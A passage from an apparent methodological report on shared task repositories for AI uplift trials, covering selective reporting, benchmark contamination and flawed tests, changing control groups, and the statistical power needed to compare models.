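The larger the share of the repository a developer has to use, the less it can favour one model through its choice of tasks. In a trial with nine of the original 12 tasks, neither model can lead by more than 3.3 points on average, and with all 12 the models tie. But uplift trials will rarely use most of a repository, because each task takes people's time. Active Site's trial had only five tasks. In practice, a larger repository therefore gives the developer more choice, unless someone else selects the tasks or the developer has to commit to them before it knows which ones suit its model.

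### Choosing which results to publish

Results can be skewed even when developers have no say over the tasks. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots, visitors type in whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies were allowed to test several versions of a model privately on the site and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models.

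To test how much this practice could raise a score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was due to chance, since each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that enters 27 versions has 27 chances of a lucky score, even if all the versions are equally good.

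Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they don't know how much Meta gained. They acknowledge that most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same site, but their experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying of Llama 4 that "the team used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". An uplift repository could detect this if it required developers to report the exact model version used in each run. But a developer could still run several trials and publish only one, and the repository couldn't detect that because the published trial might be sound.

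### What happened with rival drugs

Drug trials are a better comparison for uplift trials, because they too are randomised experiments on people and often have a sponsor with a product to sell. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) removed the drugs' names and doses from the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Two doctors who didn't know who had paid for each trial then judged which drug had done better, and in 27 of the 30 trials they picked the sponsor's drug.

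California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments* gives an example of results that could not all be right, from trials of two competing drugs made by Eli Lilly and Janssen. Lilly's drug was better in all five trials that Lilly funded, and Janssen's was better in three of the four that Janssen funded.

Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for possible sources of bias. Some concerned dosing, which is much like elicitation in an uplift trial. By the mid-1990s, research suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, with more side effects above that. Its manufacturer used 2 to 6 milligrams in some trials, while competitors consistently used more, in some cases up to 12. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, below its most effective dose of 20. The choice of patients could also introduce bias, because a newer drug may look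 better if the trial includes people who have already failed to respond to the older one. It was seldom clear from the reports whether the trials excluded such people. Heres and colleagues stress that they had no proof that any of this changed the results.

A later study, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), points to a different main cause. It compared trials that tested the same antidepressants or antipsychotics against each other but had different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor was more effective than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs studied, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own maker was involved.

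The sponsored trials were much like the others in length, dose and type of patient, and adjusting for these features hardly changed the result. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and publication bias explained most of the gap. Companies seem mainly to have run similar trials and not published the disappointing ones. Oostrom could only check recorded features, so subtler differences in design may account for some of the gap.

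This counts against the third premise, because Oostrom compared trials that used the same standard outcomes, and sponsors' drugs still looked better. But tasks vary far more across uplift trials than outcomes did across these drug trials, so the choice of tasks could be a bigger problem in uplift research than the drug trials suggest.

### Unequal help for the model

Elicitation can change a ranking in AI research as well. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks on which AI models carry out tasks by themselves. To do this, a model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its answers into actions. The paper estimated how reliable the rankings were on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of models paired with particular scaffolds were very reliable, at 0.94 or more. For rankings of the models themselves, reliability ranged from 0.15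 to 0.84, because a different scaffold could put a different model first. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised these figures by no more than about 0.10.

In an uplift trial, a person does part of what the scaffold does, so the figures don't apply directly. Still, a developer could get a better result for its own model on any set of tasks by training participants well on that model and badly on a rival's.

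Sometimes more than one setting is reasonable. In a system card for an update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it runs safety tests at the model's lowest reasoning settings, which reflect most people's use, and capability tests at the highest, which show the upper limit. If one developer ran its uplift trial at the lowest setting and another used the highest, the first developer's model could look safer only because it did less reasoning.

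### Whether anyone has shown this in an uplift trial

Nobody has publicly shown that a developer cherry-picked the tasks or results of an uplift trial, though there is evidence that developers have the opportunity to do so. The lack of proof is only mildly reassuring, because proof would require a list of the tasks a team considered and the trials it ran, and developers don't publish such lists.

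Developers also don't always choose tasks that favour their own models, or at least the effect isn't always visible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checked whether models looked better on benchmarks that leading developers had reported than on others. They did, but only by 0.12 units, on a scale where models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, and the difference was not statistically significant. The test was fairly crude, since a benchmark counted as reported if any of eight developers had ever published a score on it. If each developer had reported the benchmarks on which it beat its rivals, much of the effect would have cancelled out.

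Developers still write many of their own tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes some unfamiliar ones from OpenAI's November report. Of the two internal tests, Bio-Probe asks the model to predict the results of biology experiments, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics, and EUREKA-Bench asks it to invent methods for computational biology. An outside group, Sequitur Research, ran a third test in a simulated laboratory, but OpenAI had not yet decided what score would be worrying. OpenAI also invited two experts to try to draw dangerous ideas from the model. It published their overall verdict that the model "shows weakness" at producing such ideas, but withheld the details as potentially hazardous.

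There are good reasons for some of this. For example, unpublished experiments are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. But an outsider can't run the internal tests on a rival's model or check what the experts found. None of the four is a human uplift trial. Turner chose them for their novelty, so they don't show what share of OpenAI's tests are its own.

Outside organisations also supply tests. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge, and beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of them. A developer trying to show that its model posed little risk would be unlikely to want this result. In another report, SecureBio compared an OpenAI model with other companies' models on the same questions. Supporters of a repository want a similar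 comparison, but with human participants.

An outside test-maker may still depend on a developer. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had agreed to keep the partnership secret until o3 was announced. A repository would also need money, and AI developers are an obvious source.

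### Taking the choice away from the developer

The simplest remedy is to choose the tasks at random, which removes the bias, though the draw can still favour one model by chance. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that interpret brain scans, tested this with ten models and 22 tasks. Rankings from five randomly chosen tasks usually resembled the ranking from all 22, with a typical correlation of 0.92, but the correlation ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 depending on the draw.

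A fixed rule for choosing tasks can do better. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested one on benchmarks in which AI models operate a computer. The rule picks about 50 tasks that give scores similar to those on the full benchmark. To keep the test fair, the study left out each model's own results when choosing the tasks used to judge it. The resulting rankings correlated above 0.95 with those from the full benchmarks. On one benchmark, the average error in a model's score was 2.2 points, compared with 4.0 for a random draw balanced by difficulty. However, the error rose to over 4 points when the rule picked 49 or 51 tasks instead of 50, so the gain in score accuracy was fragile, even though the rankings held up.

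Such a rule needs many earlier results for every task, which a new repository of human trials would not have. At first, tasks would have to be chosen by an independent panel or by lottery. Whoever runs the process must also treat developers equally. No developer ran Chatbot Arena, but it still let some companies do far more private testing than others.

Pre-registration prevents a different abuse, in which a team switches tasks or outcomes after seeing the results. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) found a suspicious jump in the number of barely significant results among drug trials that had not been pre-registered. Oostrom found that the advantage of sponsored drugs was smaller after medical journals began to require pre-registration in 2005, although other rules and habits changed around the same time. For AI, *What do model reports say about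 their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that developers should publicly pre-register what evidence would indicate a substantial increase in risk.

A developer can pre-register a task that it already expects to suit its model, so pre-registration works best when somebody else chooses the task.

Supporters of a repository can fairly reply that a public list makes omissions visible. If a developer reports on three of 12 listed tasks, anyone can ask about the other nine, but nobody can ask about tasks that a developer invented and never mentioned. However, a listed task could be missing because the developer never tried it or because it didn't like the result. The UCR archive was public too, and its maintainers could see which data sets a paper had left out but not why.

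To tell the difference, readers need a list of trials as well as a list of tasks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a list of trials for new drugs. RAPS, a professional body for people who work in drug regulation, describes a study that compared 24 FDA-registered trials with what companies had published about them. In three of the four unpublished trials, the drug had done no better than a placebo, and in the fourth it had done worse than an existing drug. The study was small, but researchers could not have counted the unpublished trials without the FDA's list.

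A list of trials is of little use if teams can leave the results blank. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that pre-registration gives weak protection against selective reporting unless teams also disclose the outcomes. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to follow a similar rule and permanently publish every submitted model's score. Uplift research does not yet meet that standard, since some of its trials will probably never be made public.

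## What happens when the same tasks are reused

The fourth premise is that tasks in a shared repository still work after many teams have used them. The repository saves effort only if this is true. A task can lose its value in several ways.

When a task is reused, developers may fit their models to it, either deliberately or because the task and its answer are in the training text. They can also fit safeguards to it. If a developer tests a model on a task, adds a filter and then repeats the test, a better result may only mean that the filter blocks that task.

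People may also learn the solution, which can raise or lower uplift. In the library trial, 60% of people succeeded with the chatbot and 40% without it. If the chatbot had been trained on the answer, 90% of its users might succeed, and the uplift would rise from 20 points to 50. If the answer were also on the web, where the control group could find it, 90% of both groups might succeed and the uplift would fall to zero.

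Finally, models may improve until nearly everyone who uses one succeeds at the task, which researchers call saturation. They can then still use the task to show that AI helps, but not to tell which of two models helps more. Saturation happens sooner when models improve faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found that model abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty et al., *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

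### Repair tools and Defects4J

Defects4J, the collection of real Java bugs, became the standard benchmark for repair tools, which change a faulty program until it passes its tests. *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools* (Durieux, Martinez and colleagues, 2019) found 24 such tools for Java. Researchers had evaluated 22 of them on Defects4J and rarely used most other collections.

Durieux and colleagues tested whether the tools worked as well elsewhere by running 11 of them on 2,141 bugs from five collections. They allowed two hours for each attempt, and the experiment took 314 days of combined running time.

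| Collection | Source of the bugs | Bugs | Patched by at least one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | Six open-source projects | 395 | 187 (47%) |
| QuixBugs | 40 very short programs | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| IntroClassJava | Student programs | 297 | 62 (21%) |
| Bugs.jar | Eight open-source projects | 1,158 | 173 (15%) |
| Bears | 72 open-source projects | 251 | 25 (10%) |

All 11 tools did significantly better on Defects4J than on the other four collections combined. Durieux and colleagues conclude that the tools overfit Defects4J, meaning that they perform much better on it than on other bugs. But Bugs.jar supplies two-thirds of the bugs in the combined group, so the combined result hides differences between the collections. One tool, Cardumen, patched a smaller share of the bugs in Defects4J (4%) than in Bears (5%) or QuixBugs (10%).

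Durieux and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The tools' developers may have debugged and tuned them on Defects4J. The makers of Defects4J removed unrelated changes from each bug, which may have made the bugs easier to repair, since in at least one case it left part of the repair in the faulty version. Or Defects4J may contain more bugs of the kinds these tools can fix. Only tuning would be a problem caused by reuse. Durieux and colleagues think it the most plausible of the three but did not test it.

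Their figures give it some support. On average, 21% of attempts on Defects4J ended in an error, compared with 65% on Bugs.jar. Across all attempts, the tools produced a patch 13% of the time on Defects4J and 2% on Bugs.jar. Leaving out the attempts that ended in an error raises these rates to 16% and 7%, which narrows the relative gap considerably. The study also excluded two other tools because they worked only with Defects4J. But some errors came from the size of the Bugs.jar projects or from the study's own software, so they don't all reflect tuning. The tools also rarely crashed on the student programs, yet they patched far fewer of those bugs than of those in Defects4J.

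The study counts a patch as successful if the program passes its tests, which doesn't guarantee that the patch is correct. In an earlier study, three tools together produced patches for 47 Defects4J bugs, but correct patches for only nine of them.

Something similar could happen to uplift tasks without any dishonesty. A developer might make sure its model handled the file formats and software in the repository because its staff tested those every month. Novices would then get better help on the shared tasks than on similar work elsewhere.

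Language models can also memorise the answers. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) found 80% of the bug benchmark Defects4J in The Stack, a large collection of public code that developers use to train models. On Defects4J code, one older model correctly predicted the next five tokens (words or parts of words) 82% of the time, and two others did so 64% of the time. Models from the newer Llama 3.1 family seemed to memorise less, although one still reproduced some solution files from very little context.

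Researchers still use the collection. *ASAD* (2026), an October paper on repairing software with AI agents, argues that its models did not rely on memory, because they fixed at most 32.5% of the bugs and a model that had memorised the solutions would have fixed nearly all of them. That doesn't follow, since a model could have memorised only some of the solutions. The paper's better argument rests on research suggesting that the model families it used treat the old bugs much like unfamiliar code.

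### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each describes a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check whether a model has fixed it. To select the tasks, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, then filtered out those with problems. AI developers began to routinely quote the score when they announced new models.

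The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests rejected correct solutions over details, such as whether a new function had a name that the task description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

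The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had trouble with. But the 82 flawed tasks are still 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could legitimately pass any of them, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best models had nearly reached it. The flaws had been there from the start, but they mattered less when models failed most of the tasks. By 2026, flawed tests may have caused a large share of the remaining failures.

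OpenAI also found leaks. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning included details from the project's later release notes, which revealed a requirement missing from the task description. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or solutions from memory, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID.

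OpenAI published examples of these leaks but not the share of tasks affected, so nobody can subtract their effect from the scores. It stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. Less than five months later, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

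Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard should be trusted without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, checks for leaks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be especially useful in a repository, because readers could see whether a comparison between two models still holds without the suspect tasks. A human trial that used only one task could not be rescored this way if that task were suspect.

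### Remedies and their cost

One remedy is to keep most of the tasks private. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 programming tasks that experts wrote for a new benchmark. Pigott released 24 and held back 76. Before release, the reference solution to each task had to score full marks and the unchanged program had to score zero. Nearly half the tasks also came with alternative, lazy or deliberately misleading solutions that the scoring software had to classify correctly. This check should catch some of the flaws that OpenAI found.

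Outsiders can't inspect the 76 private tasks or run another model on them without the owner's help. The public tasks allow a partial check, but only if they resemble the private ones. Tasks would also be harder to keep secret in a human trial, because every participant sees the task and may paste it into a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers.

Fresh tasks avoid some of this. *ConDefects* (2023) is a collection of faulty programs that lets researchers select tasks by date, so they can use only those that appeared after a model's training data ends. But each model may then face different tasks. If novices succeed on 50% of last year's tasks with last year's model and on 60% of this year's tasks with this year's model, the model may have improved or the tasks may have become easier. To find out which, researchers would have to test the same model on both sets, which for an uplift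 study would mean another trial.

Researchers can also disguise an old task. Defects4J-Trans rewrites the code in Defects4J without changing what it does. *CausalRepair* (2026) reports that its repair method fixed 289 of the rewritten bugs, compared with 200 for a leading rival and 97 for the underlying language model alone. The method's lead is therefore less likely to come from memory, although a model might still recognise a familiar bug in altered code. Rewording is riskier for human tasks. Changing the names and figures in the library spreadsheet might make the error easier to notice, and researchers would have to test the new version on another group of participants to find out.

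The last option is to retire tasks. OpenAI reported results on SWE-bench Verified for 18 months and dropped it only after finding that it no longer worked as a measure. A repository could instead give each task an expiry date, which would stop a developer from keeping an old task because its model did well on it. Results from before and after a change of tasks would not be comparable unless teams ran the old and new tasks side by side for a while, which would require more participants.

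### Comparing two models directly

A fixed task can be useful even without a long series of results. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants all had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training) run faster.

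People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved in eight hours, which METR expresses as a 1.8-fold speed-up (8/4.4). This is a much better comparison than one between two separate trials, because one team randomly assigned people to the two models and gave everyone the same task.

It is still a pilot on one research task, and METR published it as a note, which gets less review than its main research posts. The speed-up also depends on the performance level at which METR compared the groups. If people with Opus 4.6 had made little progress after their fifth hour, a slightly better result with Fable 5 could count as a large time saving. The speed-up might be quite different at another point in the day.

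Without a group that has no AI, the comparison also doesn't show how much either model helps. The same 1.8 is compatible with very different answers:

| Time to reach the same result without AI (hypothetical) | Effect of Opus 4.6 (8 hours) | Effect of Fable 5 (4.4 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Takes twice as long | Takes 10% longer |
| 8 hours | No effect | 1.8 times as fast |
| 40 hours | 5 times as fast | 9 times as fast |

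For a decision about releasing a new model, comparing it directly with the older one may be more relevant than measuring uplift over no AI, because people can already use the older one. But small increases can add up without any single comparison looking alarming. If each of five successive models raised novices' success rate by a fifth over its predecessor, the last would raise it to about 2.5 times the original level. An occasional trial with a control group that has no AI would show the total increase.

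### A control group that changes

Such a control group is becoming harder to recruit. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial of software productivity. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

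METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. The raw estimates were that AI reduced task time by 18% among the returning developers and 4% among the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

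Developers who did take part often held back tasks. In surveys, 30% to 50% told METR they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had said to do without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, the measured saving falls to 12.5%.

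METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers. Other problems make the size of the error hard to judge. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. Some also reported that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions.

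One alternative METR listed in February was to give everyone a fixed task, to be done with or without AI. This would stop people from withholding the tasks on which AI helps most, and a shared repository could supply the tasks. Fixed tasks would not bring back the people who refuse to work without AI. The November pilot avoided that problem by giving everyone a model. METR also suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, which might persuade more people to accept the control condition.

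Fixed tasks have another weakness, because people with AI may choose different work. In its May 2026 post *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in the value of what people produce, and shows that the three can differ substantially. For example, a librarian with a good chatbot might replace the loans spreadsheet with a small database instead of repairing it. A trial that used the old spreadsheet would then measure uplift on a task the librarian no longer does.

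Even when people accept the control condition, they may not be comparable with earlier controls. Suppose the library trial's task, chatbot and 60% success rate with AI all stay the same for five years. Meanwhile, office workers come to rely on AI and practise formulas less, so only 25% of a new control group can repair the spreadsheet alone. Uplift rises from 20 points to 35. If search engines instead give the control group AI-written answers, and 55% succeed, uplift falls to five points. The chatbot is the same in both cases, but a repository that listed only the task and the uplift would make it seem to have improved or got worse.

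Recording the control group's success rate would show such a shift but not its cause. A team that wants to know whether this year's model helps more than last year's has to recruit participants for both models at the same time, even if the repository already holds a result for last year's model on the same task.

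## How many people and tasks a comparison needs

The fifth premise is that uplift trials can be large enough to detect differences between models. A team that recruits too few people may learn very little, even if it recruits for both models at the same time. Applying standard formulas to published results gives a rough test of this premise.

Active Site's main result depends on the nine people who completed all three central tasks: four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without it. If two more people in the AI group had completed all three, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

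Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty of a risk ratio on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling and a halving are equally far from no effect. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance, is approximately:

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

The ratio's precision here depends far more on how many people succeeded (four in one group and five in the other) than on how many were in each group. The ratio would be no more precise if each group had 7,000 people and the same numbers succeeded.

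A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here is 1.96 × 0.65, or about 1.28. Since e^1.28 is about 3.6, the interval runs from 0.79 ÷ 3.6 to 0.79 × 3.6, or from 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62.

### Detecting a doubling

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

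n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for significance. For a doubling from Active Site's control rate of 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives:

n = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 320

That is about 640 people in all, four times as many as Active Site had. Each would spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory, for a total of up to about 100,000 hours.

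The number depends heavily on how many people succeed without help:

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 746 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 318 |
| 15% | 30% | 118 |
| 40% | 80% | 20 |

Active Site's control rate is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 15%, so a team that borrowed its tasks could need from about 120 to about 750 people per group. One earlier result is still a better guide than none. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group because they expected far more people to finish than did. With the control rate they observed, they estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

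Requiring each person to succeed at several tasks also reduces the number of people who count as successes. The team expected control-group success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% on the three central tasks. If success on one task had no bearing on success on another, only 13% of people would complete all three. The team planned for 18.8% because it assumed that people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at another. A longer chain of tasks may represent the real activity better, but fewer people complete it.

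Methodologists recommend stricter standards than 80% power and a 5% significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.5%, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about false negatives, because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. They want at least 95% power. A trial that met both standards would need about 800 people per group to detect the same doubling.

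Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, however, that a team plan for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, which may be larger than a doubling. They give a fivefold increase as an example. To detect a fivefold rise, from 6.6% to 33%, a trial that met both strict standards would need only about 80 people per group, close to what Active Site had.

They also recommend equivalence testing for results that aren't significant. The team decides beforehand how much uplift would be acceptable, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. Active Site's interval ends at 2.62, so it rules out a fivefold increase for those participants and models, but not a doubling. A regulator who only needs to know whether each model stays below a high limit can therefore use trials of roughly the present size, but ranking the models is much harder.

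### Telling two models apart

Suppose two developers each run a trial of Active Site's size, with about as many successes. Each risk ratio has a standard error of 0.65 on the logarithmic scale, and a comparison between them includes the chance variation from both trials:

√(0.65² + 0.65²) ≈ 0.92

One developer's risk ratio would have to be about six times the other's for the 95% interval to rule out that the two are equal, since 1.96 × 0.92 is about 1.8 and e^1.8 is about 6.

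One trial with a group for each model does better. If a and b are the success rates with the two models and c is the rate in the control group they share, then:

(a/c) ÷ (b/c) = a/b

The comparison no longer includes the control group or its chance variation. The standard error is again about 0.65, so the two success rates would have to differ by a factor of about 3.6.

These figures are rough, because the approximation works poorly with so few successes. It also assumes four or five successes in every group, although a much better model would produce more. A threefold difference would be enough if five of 76 people succeeded with one model and 15 of 76 with the other. Allowing for these extra successes also lowers the sixfold figure for separate trials to between four and five. These are the differences that would have to appear in a trial's results. If the true difference were exactly that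 large, the results would fall short of the threshold in about half of trials.

Leading models from the same year probably differ from each other by much less than a factor of three. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate is that having AI at all raised success on a typical laboratory task by a factor of about 1.4.

A small trial that finds a significant difference will usually exaggerate it. If one model's true success rate is 1.4 times the other's, and the trial can detect only a threefold or larger difference, any significant result in the better model's favour will overstate its lead at least twofold. The 2026 guidelines cite research on the social and behavioural sciences in which replications typically found effects less than half as large as the originals.

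Easier tasks let a trial detect considerably smaller differences between models. With groups the size of Active Site's and success rates like those for growing cells (55% and 69%), a ratio of about 1.3 between two models' success rates would be enough to tell them apart.

Even then, detecting a modest difference takes many people. Suppose a rival chatbot is added to the library trial, and 70% of its users repair the spreadsheet, compared with 60% for the original. To detect this difference with 80% power, a single trial with one group per chatbot needs about 350 people per group, or 700 in all. If each developer runs its own trial, and 40% succeed in both control groups, the comparison has four groups, each with its own chance variation, and needs about 730 people per group, or 2,920 in all. This matches the guidelines' rule of thumb that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes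 about four times as many people as testing the effect itself. Only three of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had more than 1,000 participants.

### Why tasks are also a sample

These calculations allow for chance in who takes part, but not in which tasks the team used. Psychologists have argued about a similar omission for half a century. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticised the statistics in language research. A researcher who shows people 20 words usually wants to learn about words in general. If the analysis treats only the people as a sample, a few unusual words can produce a significant result that disappears with a different list.

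Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that, in extreme cases, this mistake could make false positives at least ten times as common as intended. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe the same problem in trials of psychotherapy. If researchers compare two treatments for depression using many patients but few therapists, and ignore the therapists in the analysis, one gifted therapist could make a treatment look better however many patients took part. Similarly, a task that happens to suit one model could make that model look better in an uplift trial, however many people took part.

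Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, explain that conventional power calculations fail in such experiments because they leave out the random variation between stimuli, which here means tasks. A simplified formula shows what this does to a comparison of two models:

variance of the estimated lead = τ²/k + σ²/n

Here k is the number of tasks and n is the number of people who use each model. τ measures how much one model's true lead over the other varies from task to task, and σ measures the variation among people. Adding people reduces σ²/n but not τ²/k.

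Suppose that one model's lead typically varies by 10 percentage points between tasks, so τ is 10. Suppose also that each person attempts one task and about half succeed, which makes σ about 70. The standard error of the estimated lead, in percentage points, is then:

| | 100 people per model | 1,000 people per model | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks | 8.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 16 tasks | 7.4 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

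With four tasks, a model that is truly 10 points better on average has at most about an even chance of showing a significant lead, however many people the team recruits. With 100 people per model, adding tasks makes little difference, because most of the uncertainty still comes from the people.

*Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, a paper on how psychologists design experiments, concludes that researchers gain the most power by adding people, not by giving each person more trials. That seems to weigh against adding tasks, but repeated trials of much the same kind mainly measure the same person more precisely. New tasks also show whether a model's lead extends beyond the tasks in the first test.

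A repository could make it easier to use many tasks. If other teams had already written and tested the tasks, a team could spread 200 people over 16 short ones as easily as over four, though it would learn little about any single task. It couldn't do this with eight-week laboratory projects.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the activities that matter. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticises earlier advice on choosing stimuli for implicitly assuming that any set of stimuli is a random sample. Tasks in a repository are more likely to have been chosen because they are safe, cheap and easy to score. If real attackers have to improvise and none of the tasks requires it, adding more tasks of the same kind will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error caused by leaving improvisation out.

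### What shared tasks cancel

The strongest statistical argument for a repository is that using the same tasks removes part of the variation between tasks from a comparison of models. A model's uplift on a task depends partly on how much the task lets any good model help, and partly on how well the task suits that particular model. If two developers use the same task, the first part cancels when a reader subtracts one result from the other.

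Similarly, Judd and colleagues show that when the same people take part in both conditions of an experiment, differences in their general ability don't add to the uncertainty of the comparison, but differences in how they respond to the two conditions still do.

Suppose that uplift varies between tasks by 20 points for all models alike, and by another 7 points for each model separately. If two developers each use one task, drawn at random, and have unlimited participants, the typical error in comparing them is:

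- with different tasks, √[2 × (20² + 7²)] ≈ 30 points
- with the same task, √(2 × 7²) ≈ 10 points

This is a large improvement, but adding participants will not remove the remaining 10 points. Those 10 points are the τ in the table above, so the developers would need 16 shared tasks to reduce them to 2.5.

Sharing tasks can also make a result look more general than it is. The psychologist Katie Wolsiefer warns that when researchers ignore variation between stimuli, their results apply to other people only if those people see the same stimuli. Five teams that test two models on the same four tasks may therefore agree on which model is better, while a sixth team using different tasks correctly finds the opposite.

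The figures of 20 and 7 points are invented, and current trials provide little data for replacing them. Active Site's risk ratios for its five tasks ranged from 0.85 to 1.58, but chance alone could explain that spread. Cochran's Q, a standard measure of such variation, is 2.9, and chance alone would produce about 4. This check is approximate because the same people attempted all five tasks. The trial had too few successes to reveal a difference between tasks, so AI may still have helped more with some than with others.

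*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a study with more tasks but far fewer people. Five participants tried to reproduce the results of 20 research papers, with and without help from an AI agent. The agent had a statistically significant positive effect, but the sample was too small to show whether the agent helped more in some academic fields than in others.

### Pooling tasks and trials

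Hong and colleagues tried to get more from their few successes by partial pooling. One alternative would have been to analyse every task separately, which wastes whatever the tasks have in common. Another would have been to assume that AI had the same effect on all of them. Partial pooling is a compromise, and in a simple version each task's estimate becomes:

w × (the task's own result) + (1 − w) × (the average over all tasks), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

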